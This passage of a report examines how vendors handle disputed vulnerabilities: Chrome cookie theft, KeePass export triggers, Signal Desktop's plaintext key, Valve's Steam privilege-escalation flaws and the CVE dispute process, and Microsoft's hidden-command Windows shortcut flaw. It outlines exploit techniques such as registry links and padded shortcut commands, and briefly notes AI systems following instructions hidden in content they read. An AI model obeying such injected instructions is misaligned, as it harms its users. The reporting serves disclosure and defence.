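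Schuh had dismissed boundaries inside a user account, and Google partly avoided that objection by putting the check outside the account, where Windows does maintain a boundary. An attacker can still inject code into Chrome, because Chrome runs inside the account. So Google promised only to make theft harder and "noisier".

This time the reason appears to have been evidence about real attackers. Google cited the continuing risk from cookie theft, although its announcement includes no figures for thefts or the reduction it expected. It did not say the old argument was wrong, and Chromium still lists infected machines as outside Chrome's threat model. Google has since gone further with Device Bound Session Credentials, which tie a login to one device, so a cookie stolen by malware should be of little use elsewhere. Privacy Guides (2026) reported in April that they had reached Windows users in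 Chrome 146.

### KeePass and its settings file

KeePass keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted file that opens with a master password. Users can also set triggers, which automate tasks such as backups. In January 2023 a CVE record described how an attacker who could write to KeePass's settings file could use a trigger to export all the passwords in readable form. According to Slashdot's summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, the export ran without notifying the user or asking for the master password.

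NIST's *CVE-2023-24055* (2023), the entry in the American vulnerability database, dates from 21 January and covers KeePass versions up to 2.53. It includes the vendor's objection that the password database is "not intended to be secure" against someone with that much access to the computer. MITRE's underlying record, *CVE-2023-24055*, has the tag "disputed".

KeePass' *Security Issues* explains that someone who can write to the settings file can typically write to the user's whole profile folder, and could put malware there that starts at the next login. With the portable version of KeePass, which runs without installation, the same person could replace the program itself. Protecting the settings file would therefore achieve little against them, and *Security Issues* states that "KeePass cannot magically run securely in an insecure environment".

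In *Improve the security of password exports* on SourceForge, a user asked KeePass's developer, Dominik Reichl, to make the program ask for confirmation before an export. Reichl replied that an existing option did this if an administrator enforced it, and recommended reading the help pages. The user asked why people trusted KeePass more than a spreadsheet, why the homepage did not mention the risk, and "why do I need keepass ?" if only a secure environment could prevent these attacks.

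In *Password-stealing “vulnerability” reported in KeePass*, Ducklin saw merit on both sides. If this was a vulnerability, the command that deletes files might be one too, since it also lets a person with access to an account do damage. But KeePass took great trouble to defeat keyloggers, which record what people type, yet it made stealing the passwords surprisingly easy, even without administrator rights.

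On 27 January the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2023) warned users in *An attacker who has write access to the KeePass configuration file* that there would be no patch. It suggested that organisations lock down the settings or consider another password manager. The Dutch authorities also issued a warning.

KeePass released a patch thirteen days after the Belgian warning. Version 2.53.1 came out on 9 February, according to SnapFiles' *KeePass Password Safe has been updated 3 times*, and KeePass (2023) says in its release notes that the program "now always asks for the current master key" before an export. That same day Willy (2023), in *2.53.1*, complained of having to enter the master password twice, because a trigger exported a backup whenever the database opened. Another user replied that the new prompt was by design, but Willy had already gone back to the old version.

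Some critics thought the repair was worthless. PV, in *Activity for PV*, tested it and found the second password request looked almost the same as the first, so ordinary users would assume they had mistyped, enter the password again and approve the attacker's export. Version 2.54, released on 3 June, dealt with much of this. KeePass (2023) gave the confirmation window a yellow-orange banner and a button labelled "Confirm Export". More importantly, it moved triggers into a settings file that applies to all users, and switched off any trigger that was not already there. In a normal installation that file is in the program's own folder, which ordinary accounts can't change. An attacker now needed administrator rights to add a trigger, a restriction that Windows enforces.

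Publicity seems to explain the timing. KeePass had described the problem on its website since at least April 2019, as Slashdot's summary notes, and the attacker's position had not changed. gHacks' *KeePass 2.53.1 password manager resolves vulnerability controversy* also interpreted the first patch as a response to public concern, and suggested that Reichl might not have changed his mind. KeePass still says the problem is "not really a security vulnerability".

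KeePass responded differently to a second report that spring. A researcher known as vdohney showed that an attacker on a compromised device could recover the master password from the computer's memory, even while the database was locked. This attacker was also already on the machine, but within weeks a fix was on the way, as Dissent (2023) reported in *KeePass exploit helps retrieve cleartext master password, fix coming soon*. The likely reason is that KeePass's manual claims that someone who copies the program's memory will find no sensitive data in it. vdohney's finding showed that this claim was false, while the settings-file report concerned something KeePass had never claimed to prevent.

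The KeePass project later handled a milder disagreement the same way it had handled the one over the export prompt. In a code review sponsored by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the reviewers proposed that KeePass show a confirmation window before running commands contained in its entries. In the notes for version 2.57.1, the project replied that this was not a security issue but that it liked the idea, and it added the window, switched on by default.

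### Signal Desktop's key

Signal's main safety claim is end-to-end encryption, which means only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages. Signal Desktop stores the messages it receives in an encrypted database on the user's computer. In 2018 the researcher Nathaniel Suchy found that the app kept the key to this database in an ordinary text file on the same computer (Security Affairs, *Message Decryption Key for Signal Desktop application stored in plain text*).

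BleepingComputer asked Signal about this and got no answer, but a Signal support manager told a user on the company's forum that the key "was never intended to be a secret", and that Signal Desktop had never claimed to encrypt data stored on the computer. Slashdot's *After Criticism, Signal Agrees to Secure Plain-Text Encryption Keys* reprints the reply.

This statement clearly excluded a threat from scope, but it appeared in a forum thread. Tsai (2024), a round-up of opinions, calls the explanation curious because Signal had chosen a database that encrypts its contents, which suggests that somebody meant to keep them private. It also quotes the developer Saagar Jha, who did not blame people for being horrified but wanted them to know that such storage was standard industry practice.

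Little happened for six years. In 2024 Pavel Durov, founder of the rival messenger Telegram, began criticising Signal's security, and Elon Musk wrote that Signal had "known vulnerabilities" it was not addressing. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Crossfire over messaging security* notes that Musk offered no evidence. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, rejected the charge. The security researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk then drew attention to the old problem with the key. Signal answered that an attacker would need full access to the computer. 9to5Mac disputed this, because some malware can read plain text files without it.

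In April 2024 Tom Plant, an independent developer, submitted a fix to Signal on GitHub, titled *Protect database encryption key with Electron safeStorage*. It encrypted the key using the operating system's key store, and Plant called it a simple mitigation. By July Signal had agreed to make such a change.

Signal's developers had reason to be careful, since a user whose computer loses the key also loses the messages. On 24 July ayumi-signal and Indutny (2024), in *Linux*, added an error message for people whose system had switched to a different key store and could no longer supply the key. According to a Signal developer's statement reposted on Nostr, a temporary fallback would let users recover their messages with the old key, which Signal would remove after wide testing. While the old key remained, the change can't have protected much. Signal later extended the encryption to attachments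 and other media, beginning with version 7.18.0, after what *Resource Decryption On-the-Fly in Electron* calls feedback from the community.

The technical facts were the same in 2024 as in 2018, so publicity probably prompted the change, helped by a volunteer who had already done some of the work. The new protection is modest. Signal Desktop uses Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, and on Windows Electron's key storage depends on DPAPI, the service Google had just found inadequate against infostealers. Some Linux systems have no suitable key store, and Electron's *safeStorage* documentation describes a weaker fallback for them.

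### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument holds when the attacker has full control of the account. The KeePass manual gives the example of spyware that could hide the real KeePass, display an imitation and wait for the owner to type the master password. No feature inside KeePass can prevent this, because the owner is typing into the imitation. Similar tricks would work against Chrome and Signal.

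Even so, these attacks are impossible to stop partly because of how the operating system is designed. KeePass points out that Windows and Linux intentionally let programs with equal rights manipulate one another. Other systems are stricter. Chromium normally treats a user who gets around an employer's browser policy as a local attacker, which puts the report out of scope. On ChromeOS, Google's own operating system, the same report may count as a security bug because the browser and the system are more closely integrated. A developer whose exclusion depends on the platform needs to review it whenever the platform changes.

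The argument is much weaker when the attacker has only partial access. A thief who gets a backup of Signal Desktop's folder from before the change can't run anything on the computer or watch anyone type, but the backup contains both the messages and the key. If the key is in the operating system's store instead, the messages in the backup are far harder to read. KeePass allows for such cases when it says that write access to its settings file is "typically" equivalent to much wider access.

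A colleague alone with an unlocked computer for two minutes could install spyware, but most colleagues would not know how, and many who would click a "show" button would never install it. A screen lock is the better defence, as Chrome's team says, but a prompt protects people who forget to lock their screens.

Some malware takes only what is easy to steal. Criminals who run infostealers want many victims for little effort, so an obstacle that a determined attacker could overcome may still protect a lot of people. The KeePass project accepts this reasoning elsewhere. It offers a feature that protects passwords from keyloggers, and admits that spyware which also watches the clipboard would defeat it. The project therefore can't reject a prompt before exports just because some attackers would get past it. It would have to argue that the prompt burdens users too much for what it prevents, and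 users like Willy are some evidence for that. The benefit of such obstacles may also fade as malware improves, probably faster with Chrome, where one successful bypass gives criminals access to a huge number of computers.

The remaining worry is false comfort, which depends on what users already believe. Hickson assumed that a prompt would make people careless, and Kember assumed that they already thought their passwords were safe. Neither had measured this. Kember's assumption seems more plausible for people who came from Safari and were used to a prompt. If they already felt safe, leaving out the prompt did nothing to correct them. A vendor worried about false comfort can also tell users what it does not protect against. Google did so in an FAQ for people who report bugs, KeePass in its help pages and Signal in a forum reply. A warning on the homepage, which one KeePass user asked for,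 would have been better because more users would see it.

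## Valve in 2019 and the procedure for disputed vulnerabilities

The developers of Chrome, KeePass and Signal judged complaints about their own software. In 2019 the games company Valve had a contractor judge a complaint first. The contractor rejected the reported fault under one of Valve's exclusions, but Valve later said it had never meant the exclusion to cover that fault. The fault also received a record in the CVE system, which has the only standing procedure for outsiders to overrule a software vendor on whether something is a vulnerability.

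### The flaw in Steam

Valve runs Steam, a shop and launcher for computer games. On Windows, Steam installs a background service that runs with the highest rights on the machine and that any user can start or stop. Vasily Kravets, a researcher at a Moscow security company, explains in Advanced Monitoring's *Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day* that when the service started, it gave every user full control of each of Steam's entries in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

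A registry entry can be a link to another entry. Kravets linked one of Steam's entries to a protected entry elsewhere and restarted the service, which followed the link and gave all users full control of the protected entry. He then did the same with the entry that specifies which program Windows runs as its installer service. He changed that entry to specify his own program and started the installer service, which ran his program with the highest rights.

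This is privilege escalation, and the attacker must already be able to run a program on the computer. That requirement is easy to meet on Steam, because its purpose is to run other people's programs. Kravets pointed out that a free game from an unknown developer could use the flaw to switch off the antivirus software or steal any user's private data.

### Two rejections and a ban on publishing

Valve ran its bug bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles such programmes for many companies. HackerOne's staff reviewed reports before Valve did. Kravets sent his report on 15 June 2019 with a working demonstration. The next day a HackerOne employee marked it "not applicable", because Valve excluded attacks that require "the ability to drop files in arbitrary locations".

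Kravets objected that his attack involved no file operations, and HackerOne reopened the report. A second employee reproduced the attack, confirmed it on 2 July and passed it on for repair. On 20 July a third employee marked the report "not applicable" again, repeating the earlier reason and adding that the attack required physical access to the user's device. The added reason was wrong, because a downloaded game could carry out the attack without its author being near the device.

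Both exclusions were in Valve's published rules. On 19 February 2019, four months before the report, Valve had added the exclusion about dropping files. The rules also let Valve decide what was out of scope "in its sole discretion". Valve revised the rules on 25 July, five days after the second rejection, but changed only the parts about games.

Kravets had told HackerOne that he would publish after 30 July, 45 days after his report. On 2 August another employee told him that the discussion was closed and that he must not publish. This was consistent with Valve's rules, under which Valve did not consent to publication of reports it had marked out of scope. Until February 2019, Valve had withheld consent only if it had also taken no corrective action. It then changed the "and" between these conditions to "or", so either was enough.

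If such a report describes no vulnerability, attackers gain nothing from reading it, so a company seems to have little reason to keep it secret. Valve could have answered that a report outside the scope of a reward programme may still describe a real danger, and that secrecy then makes sense while somebody prepares a fix. But in July 2019, Kravets had no sign that anybody was preparing one.

### Publication and reversal

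Kravets published his findings on 7 August. He had heard nothing from Valve itself, and he speculated that the company might want such flaws in Steam as a kind of legal back door. HackerOne reopened the report that day and asked him for more arguments about its importance, but added that Valve would not fix something it had judged not applicable.

Another researcher, Matt Nelson, then announced that he had found the same flaw, and released code that exploited it. Computing's *Valve admits mistake in rejecting zero-day vulnerability report by security researcher* reports that Nelson had told Valve about it in June and that his report was also rejected as out of scope. According to Packt Hub, he also wrote to Valve directly. Valve acknowledged the message, told him not to expect further communication, and sent none.

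Valve released a fix to all users on 13 August, and two days later another researcher showed how to get around it. By then Kravets had found a second flaw. In Vice's *Hacker Drops Steam Zero Day After Being Banned*, he said he asked HackerOne what to do with it because he did not want to repeat the experience. He said Valve banned him from its programme five days later. He published the second flaw on 20 August (The Next Web, 2019).

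Advanced Monitoring's *One more Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day* describes how it worked. Before the Steam service loaded a certain code file, it checked the file's signature to make sure the code was genuine. The service opened the file six times in the process. Kravets gave it the genuine file the first five times and his own file the sixth time, after the check.

Valve reversed its position on 22 August. In a statement quoted in The Register's *Steam cleaned of zero-day security holes*, it said that "misinterpretation of the rules" had led to the exclusion of a serious attack, and it told Vice that turning Kravets away "was a mistake". By 27 August Valve had released fixes for both flaws to all users, lifted the ban and paid Kravets a reward. HackerOne said that it had never banned him from its platform. That was true, but Valve had banned him from its own programme,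 so he could not report Steam flaws through HackerOne.

Kravets received two rejections and an order not to publish during 53 days of private correspondence. Valve admitted its error and introduced a new rule within 15 days of his going public.

### What Valve had meant to exclude

Valve said it had intended to exclude only reports of Steam "being instructed to launch previously installed malware" with the local user's rights. If a malicious program replaces a file in Steam's folder and Steam later runs that file with the logged-in user's rights, the program gains nothing, because it already had those rights. This part of the Chrome security team's argument about local attackers is sound. Kravets's program, however, started with an ordinary user's rights and ended with the highest rights on the machine.

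Valve's rule was not worded as Valve intended, but even as worded it did not cover Kravets's report. An ordinary Windows user cannot put files in arbitrary locations, because Windows protects its own folders. Read literally, the rule excluded attackers who already had roughly the powers that Kravets's attack was designed to obtain. HackerOne's first and third reviewers seem to have read it as excluding any attack that begins with a program on the user's computer, which is far broader than what Valve wrote or intended.

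The replacement rule of 22 August still excludes malware that plants content for Steam to run as the local user. It covers cases where malware can gain higher rights through Steam without anyone entering an administrator's password or confirming a UAC dialog, as well as any unauthorised change to the Steam service. Valve's rules still contained this text in May 2025. Valve therefore treats the use of Steam to bypass the UAC prompt as in scope, although Microsoft does not count that prompt as a security boundary.

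The new text is better mainly because it describes what the attacker gains. A reviewer can check whether a program started with ordinary rights and ended with administrator rights. The old text described a technique, so the reviewer had to guess why Valve cared about it.

Valve did not say who had misinterpreted the rules. Nelson could believe that HackerOne's staff had misread them, though he found it "mind-blowing" that they had missed the importance of privilege escalation. But HackerOne attributed the decision to Valve in its message of 7 August, and Valve had also heard from Nelson directly, so both companies probably share the blame.

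### A first judge whom the vendor pays

HackerOne was working for Valve when it rejected the report. A platform in this position applies rules that its client wrote and can change at will. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a report, the client's engineers waste time and may complain, but the client may never find out about a report that was wrongly rejected. Even honest reviewers can lean towards rejection under these conditions.

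Such a filter is useful because vendors receive many worthless reports. Valve said that over two years it had paid more than $675,000 to 263 researchers, who had helped it correct roughly 500 security issues, so the programme worked for many people. These figures don't show how many valid reports Valve turned away. Besides Kravets and Nelson, at least one other finder was unhappy. RACK911 Labs' *Steam (macOS)* describes a "terrible experience" reporting a privilege escalation flaw in the Mac version of Steam.

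The more serious problem was that Kravets had no way to appeal. He could argue with HackerOne's staff, but nobody independent of Valve could review the decision, and only publicity changed it. Nelson advised companies not to exclude privilege escalation altogether. If they did exclude it, he wrote, they should "give researchers a place to go that isn't Twitter".

Nelson had received a better response from Electronic Arts (EA) that same year. In March 2019 he reported a very similar flaw in Origin, EA's game launcher. There too, a service that any user could restart gave everyone full control of a file, and an attacker could use a link to make the service give the same control over a protected file. The timeline in enigma0x3's *CVE-2023-4632*, a page of Nelson's reports, shows that EA acknowledged his message the next day. Within about three weeks, EA had rated the flaw as high severity and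 found other variants.

EA took almost nine months to release the fix, partly because early attempts broke older games, and Nelson kept the flaw secret throughout. Valve released its first patch only six days after Kravets published, but the patch was faulty, and attackers had full instructions in the meantime. Researchers are willing to wait for a vendor that handles reports well, which gives it time to repair the flaw properly.

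Some companies still exclude all vulnerabilities that require local system access. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, for example, puts them out of scope for all its services. This exclusion probably matters less for GitHub than it would for Valve, since GitHub is mainly a website.

### Who may issue a CVE record

MITRE's *CVE-2019-14743* (2019) is the official record of Kravets's first flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit that helps run the CVE Program, published it on 7 August, the day he went public, so the flaw was in the international catalogue while Valve still considered it out of scope. In an early version, which VulDB's *CVE-2019-14743 in Steam Client* preserves, MITRE labelled the flaw "DISPUTED" and explained that Steam's threat model reportedly excluded such attacks. MITRE last edited the text on 5 September, two weeks after Valve's admission, and the label is now gone.

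The organisations that may issue records are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). By May 2026 they numbered more than 500, including vendors, national response teams, research groups and bug bounty companies, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). The CVE Program rules in force since 25 August 2026 usually let a vendor that is a CNA decide first on its own products.

A vendor with this power cannot rely only on its own list of exclusions. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", or as conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy can include a reasonable expectation that the vendor never wrote down. The rules list an increase in an attacker's access as an example of a security impact. They also forbid a CNA to refuse a record solely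 because of the type of technology, such as AI.

If a vendor concludes that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule for a vendor that denies one. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should issue the record, so that people can at least identify and discuss the problem. CNAs may also recognise previously excluded vulnerabilities when attitudes change, as happened with protocols that send data unencrypted.

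### One report, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software that comes with a printer. The software's update service has the highest privileges on the computer and will run any file an ordinary program gives it. The printer company is a CNA for its own products, and its bounty rules exclude attacks that require local access.

The researcher reports the flaw through the bounty programme, and a reviewer rejects it as out of scope. The researcher gets no reward but can still ask the company, as a CNA, for a CVE record. The CVE Program rules require the company to offer a way to make this request whose terms don't restrict issuing or publishing records. A company that accepted requests only through a programme with a publication ban like Valve's would probably break this rule, and would then lose its right to decide first.

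The company now has to apply the CVE Program's definition. An ordinary program gains the highest rights, which increases the attacker's access and violates a policy that Windows enforces between users. The rule on physical attacks does not help the company, because the attacker never touches the printer or the computer. On these facts, the company should issue a record.

If the company refuses to issue a record, the next step depends on its reason and on whether the flaw is public. If the flaw is still secret and the company admits that the vulnerability exists, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, an organisation that issues records when no other CNA will. If the flaw is still secret and the company denies that there is any vulnerability, the researcher has to try to settle the matter with the company and then use the dispute procedure.

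Disputes can go up to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, and from there to a top-level Root. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, describe one such case. A vendor and a second CNA acting for a researcher disagreed about whether a report described a vulnerability. The second CNA took the dispute to MITRE as top-level Root, MITRE put the two in contact, and the second CNA eventually published a record.

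The researcher could also publish the flaw, as Kravets did. The company then has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or stays silent, a Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root finds that it does, the Root must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to issue a record within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The researcher could therefore have a record about six days after publishing. These deadlines apply only to public flaws, which gives an impatient researcher a reason to publish before a fix exists.

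Small changes to the facts would change the likely result. If the update service ran the file with only the ordinary user's rights, the attacker would gain nothing and there would probably be no vulnerability. If the attack required someone to open the printer and connect wires to its circuit board, the rule on physical attacks would normally let the company refuse. A way around a protection known to be imperfect, such as malware detection, should not usually count as a vulnerability.

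Once the record exists, users can look up the flaw and many security tools will find it. The printer company still doesn't have to fix anything or pay the researcher. If it continues to object, the record may get a "disputed" tag.

### The "disputed" tag

The "disputed" tag means that someone contests the record, and it must come with an explanation. The tag can be temporary or indefinite and, unlike rejection, does not withdraw the record, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. The Steam record lost its tag when the vendor conceded, while the KeePass record still has one. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, as archived in 2024, allowed a CNA of last resort to publish a record with the tag even if the evidence did not prove that a vulnerability existed.

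The tag leaves the disagreement open, but it prevents the vendor from keeping the report out of the catalogue just by objecting, and it lets readers see the objection. This is often a reasonable result for a dispute about an exclusion, since both sides may agree on what the attack does and disagree only about whose job it is to prevent it.

Few CVE records get the "disputed" tag. In January 2026, Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, reported counts in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of the 40,480 records numbered for 2025, he found 120 with the tag and 18 that the programme had rejected after a dispute. For 2024, he found 105 tagged and 82 rejected after a dispute. Over the three years from 2023 to 2025, 351 disputed records remained in place and 117 had been rejected, so about three quarters had not been rejected.

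Beardsley suggested that most records may be sound, or that the procedure may be so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it. His count covers only reports that received a record number, so it can't show how many researchers gave up after a vendor's first refusal. Those cases matter most for judging whether the appeal works.

There is also no equivalent procedure for AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities, though Cattell and colleagues have proposed an independent panel for them.

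### Funding and control since 2025

Kravets had less to rely on in 2019, because VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates the first version of the dispute policy to September 2022 and the second to July 2025. The CVE Board can now revoke a CNA's status for serious or repeated breaches of the rules, but the system still depends heavily on MITRE, which is the programme's secretariat, a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort. MITRE can therefore hear a dispute and then write the record. It does not have a vendor's interest in the result, but a researcher who thinks MITRE is wrong has few other places to appeal.

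The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE warned that the American government might not renew the contract that paid for the programme's website and about a dozen analysts. The Record reports that the government extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. The American cybersecurity agency CISA later published two documents in which it appeared to assert control over the programme, while other groups worked on alternatives. MITRE still held its three roles under the August 2026 rules.

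Vendors have gained more influence over how serious their own faults look. NIST used to add its own severity score to CVE records in its vulnerability database, and security teams use such scores to decide what to repair first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that NIST would no longer routinely do this if the CNA had already supplied a score. NIST also set aside its backlog of unanalysed records from before March 2026, which it had been unable to clear (NIST, 2026). A vendor that loses an argument about whether a local attack is a vulnerability can still give it a low score, and NIST will not routinely add its own.

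## Attacks that deceive the user: exclusions and the Windows shortcut case

Kravets's attack on Steam needed a program on the user's computer but no further help from the user. Many other attacks work only if somebody falls for a trick. Companies usually ban testing that deceives people, and they have good reasons to. But some vendors also reject reports of product faults because an attacker could exploit them only by tricking the user, and those rejections are often harder to justify.

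### Why outsiders may not test by deception

US federal agencies must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how they may look for security flaws and where to report them. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* does not permit "social engineering (e.g. phishing, vishing), or any other non-technical vulnerability testing". Phishing uses deceptive messages, often to obtain passwords, and vishing does the same by telephone. The government's service for .gov web addresses uses the clause unchanged in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*.

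One reason for the ban is consent. A company can let strangers attack its server, but an employee who gets a fake message from the payroll office hasn't agreed to be tested, and may end up frightened, embarrassed or in trouble with a manager. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* also ban tricks on GitHub's users, for whom the company could hardly consent. The Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) gives a different reason, that such tests can disrupt an organisation's normal work.

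The law is another reason for these exclusions. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to computers without authorisation, so a disclosure policy has to state what the organisation authorises. Under CISA's template, an agency promises not to pursue legal action against researchers who try in good faith to follow the policy. That promise doesn't cover a researcher who tricks a clerk into revealing a password and logs in with it, and the researcher may have committed a crime.

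The ban is only a default. The Department of Justice notes that the word "vulnerability" typically doesn't cover social engineering, but that an organisation might include it in its programme, for instance to check whether its security training is adequate.

None of these reasons applies to a researcher who, working alone, discovers that a program displays misleading information, because this harms nobody and involves no break-in. But the rules are sometimes worded loosely enough to exclude such reports anyway. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, excludes "findings derived primarily from social engineering" in its *Standard Disclosure Terms*. It explains that it excludes some types of report because they are "dangerous to assess" and others because they have little security impact on the client, but it doesn't specify which reason applies to social engineering. The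 same list excludes bugs in the user interface. A hurried reviewer could reject a report about a deceptive dialog box under either exclusion, unless the client's own rules, which take precedence, allow it.

### How many breaches involve deception

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, supplied anonymised cases from October 2024 to November 2025, and Verizon sorted them with one classification scheme.

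Social engineering was the main pattern in 16% of the breaches. Verizon also counted how attackers first got in. Phishing accounted for 16% and pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, for 6%. If these categories don't overlap, attackers got in through deception about 22% of the time. The most common way in was a software vulnerability, at 31%.

A much larger figure from the same report, 62%, is the share of breaches with a "human element", which includes cases where nobody was deceived, such as an employee exposing a database by mistake. In a breakdown from the 2025 edition, which DomainTools reproduces, the human element included credential abuse (32%) and plain errors (14%) as well as social attacks (23%).

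Verizon's cases include only breaches that somebody noticed and shared, so they are not a random sample. The figures also don't separate deceptions that relied on a misleading screen from those that needed only a convincing phone call. Better interfaces can't prevent deception by phone, so they could prevent only part of the 22%, and nobody seems to know how large that part is.

### When the vendor blames the trick

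Microsoft's Raymond Chen gives an example of the vendor's reasoning in *Dubious security vulnerability* (April 2025). He describes a ten-page report about Windows shortcuts, the small files that open a program or document stored elsewhere. The reporter had created a shortcut that installed malware and assumed a user would open it. The reporter's screenshots showed Windows warning that the publisher was unknown and that this type of file could harm the computer. Chen concluded that "there is no technical security vulnerability here", only social engineering.

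On those facts, Chen was right. A shortcut can do anything its user can do, and the report showed only that people who ignore a true warning may be harmed. But one reader objected that many Windows users don't know a shortcut can run commands, and suggested a dialog showing what the shortcut was about to open.

This reasoning is weaker when the complaint is about the information the user gets. In April 2024 the security company Trend Micro reported through its bug bounty programme, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), that Windows did not warn people about unsafe actions involving ZIP archives. Microsoft replied two weeks later that this was by design, according to ZDI's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows ZIP File Insufficient UI Warning Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Some AI developers have since similarly treated prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in content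 it reads, as the user's error.

### The shortcut that hid its command

A few months after the ZIP report, ZDI sent Microsoft another report about shortcuts. Unlike the report Chen mocked, this one described a case where Windows hid something from the user.

A Windows shortcut can contain a command that runs when someone opens the shortcut. A suspicious user can first check the "Target" field in the shortcut's Properties window, which is supposed to show the command. Windows displayed only the first 260 characters there, although a command could run to tens of thousands, and gave no sign that anything was missing. Attackers used blank characters to push the harmful part past that limit. They also made the shortcuts look like ordinary documents, which was easier because Windows never shows the file ending that identifies a shortcut.

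In March 2025, Trend Micro's *ZDI-CAN-25373* described nearly 1,000 malicious shortcuts that used this concealment, in campaigns going back to 2017. Eleven state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used it, nearly half of them North Korean. Nearly 70% of the activity aimed mainly at espionage and information theft, and over 20% at financial gain. Trend Micro thought the true number of attempts was probably much higher.

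Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, so it had some interest in making them sound alarming. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that two other security companies also found the technique, HarfangLab in attacks on governments in Eastern Europe and Arctic Wolf in attacks on European diplomats in the autumn of 2025. Trend Micro doesn't report how many victims looked at the Properties window before they opened the file. Without that number, one can't tell how much of the attackers' success came from the false display and how much from the disguise.

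### Microsoft's answers

The correspondence between the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) and Microsoft appears in ZDI's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). ZDI reported the flaw on 20 September 2024. A week later, Microsoft replied that the flaw did not meet the bar for servicing, the severity test in its criteria for Windows. ZDI sent more information in November, Microsoft confirmed its decision on 3 March 2025, and ZDI published on 18 March.

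Microsoft then told reporters that it would consider a fix in a future release. It also argued that users typically don't inspect a file's properties and that its Defender software could detect the technique, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Silently Mitigated Exploited LNK Vulnerability*.

After the attacks on diplomats brought more criticism, Microsoft published formal guidance on 1 November 2025. It said it did not consider the flaw a vulnerability, because of "the user interaction involved" and because Windows already warns people that shortcuts are untrusted. This went further than its 2024 position that the flaw fell below the bar for servicing, since a flaw can fall below that bar and still be a vulnerability.

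### One flaw with two scores

Microsoft had not given the flaw a CVE number when the news broke, according to The Record's *Poisoned Windows shortcuts found to be a favorite*. ZDI can issue CVE records itself, and it published CVE-2025-9491 on 26 August 2025. ZDI therefore wrote the official description of its own discovery, whereas the usual worry is that vendors judge their own products.

ZDI rated the severity 7.0 out of 10, or "high". In December, CISA added its own rating of 3.3, or "low", to the same record, MITRE's *Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). CISA rated it 4.6, or "medium", under a newer version of the scoring system.

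The gap between the two scores comes mostly from what each organisation counted as damage. ZDI assumed a severe loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which a hidden command could cause once it runs. CISA counted only a slight loss of integrity, roughly the harm done by the misleading display itself. The scores therefore reflect the disagreement between ZDI and Microsoft. The higher score is reasonable if you think the display helped to cause the infection, and the lower one is reasonable if you think the user's decision caused it. Despite Microsoft's denial, the record had no "disputed" tag when CISA added to it on 5 December.

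### A change without an announcement

By the time Microsoft published its guidance, it had already changed the Properties window in its newest versions of Windows to show the whole command. According to CISA's entry in the CVE record, the change came with Windows 11 25H2 and with the October 2025 updates for Windows 11 24H2 and Windows Server 2025.

Kolšek (2025), in *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491*, first dated the change to November. Kolšek, whose company sells its own patches for Windows, then learned that Microsoft had shipped it in June and found that one of the company's test machines had it in August. Microsoft may have switched it on gradually, which would explain why the dates differ. Microsoft did not list it as a security fix, and a spokesperson did not directly confirm the change when The Hacker News asked about it.

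In December 2025 Kolšek found that Windows Server 2016, 2019 and 2022 had not received the change, although Microsoft still supported all three. On systems that have it, the full command appears in a single-line field, so users have to copy a long command into a text editor to read it. The change also doesn't protect people who open a shortcut without checking it. Kolšek's company released a patch that truncates any command longer than 260 characters and displays an alert when a user opens the shortcut. Kolšek argued that this would have broken the malicious shortcuts that Trend Micro found, though attackers could write shorter commands.

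### Whose mistake it was

Microsoft's best argument is that no software can stop every deception. An attacker can always invent a story to explain away whatever the screen shows. If every harmful act a user agrees to counted as a product fault, any program that opens files would be permanently defective. Windows warns people about downloaded shortcuts, and Outlook and the main Office programs block them. A correct Properties window would probably have saved few victims, since few people look at it. Kolšek agrees with this last point, and thinks people cautious enough to look would probably not have opened the file anyway.

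The researchers reply that Windows was also at fault. Trend Micro classifies the flaw as a misrepresentation of critical information, because Windows did not show what a person needed to judge the file. Kolšek at first sided with Microsoft, thinking that a careful user could scroll through the field to find the rest of the command. After realising that Windows had cut the command off, Kolšek decided that the issue was "trust in the user interface", since even an expert would expect the window to show everything. Kolšek also thought Microsoft exaggerated in claiming that Windows warns users "several times". In the attacks that researchers had described, Windows must have warned users only once, and an attacker can avoid even that warning by getting around the mark that Windows puts on downloaded files.

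Microsoft's points about warnings and habits are good reasons to rate the flaw as minor, but not to deny that it was a flaw, since a fuel gauge that reads "full" on an empty tank is faulty even if most drivers never look at it.

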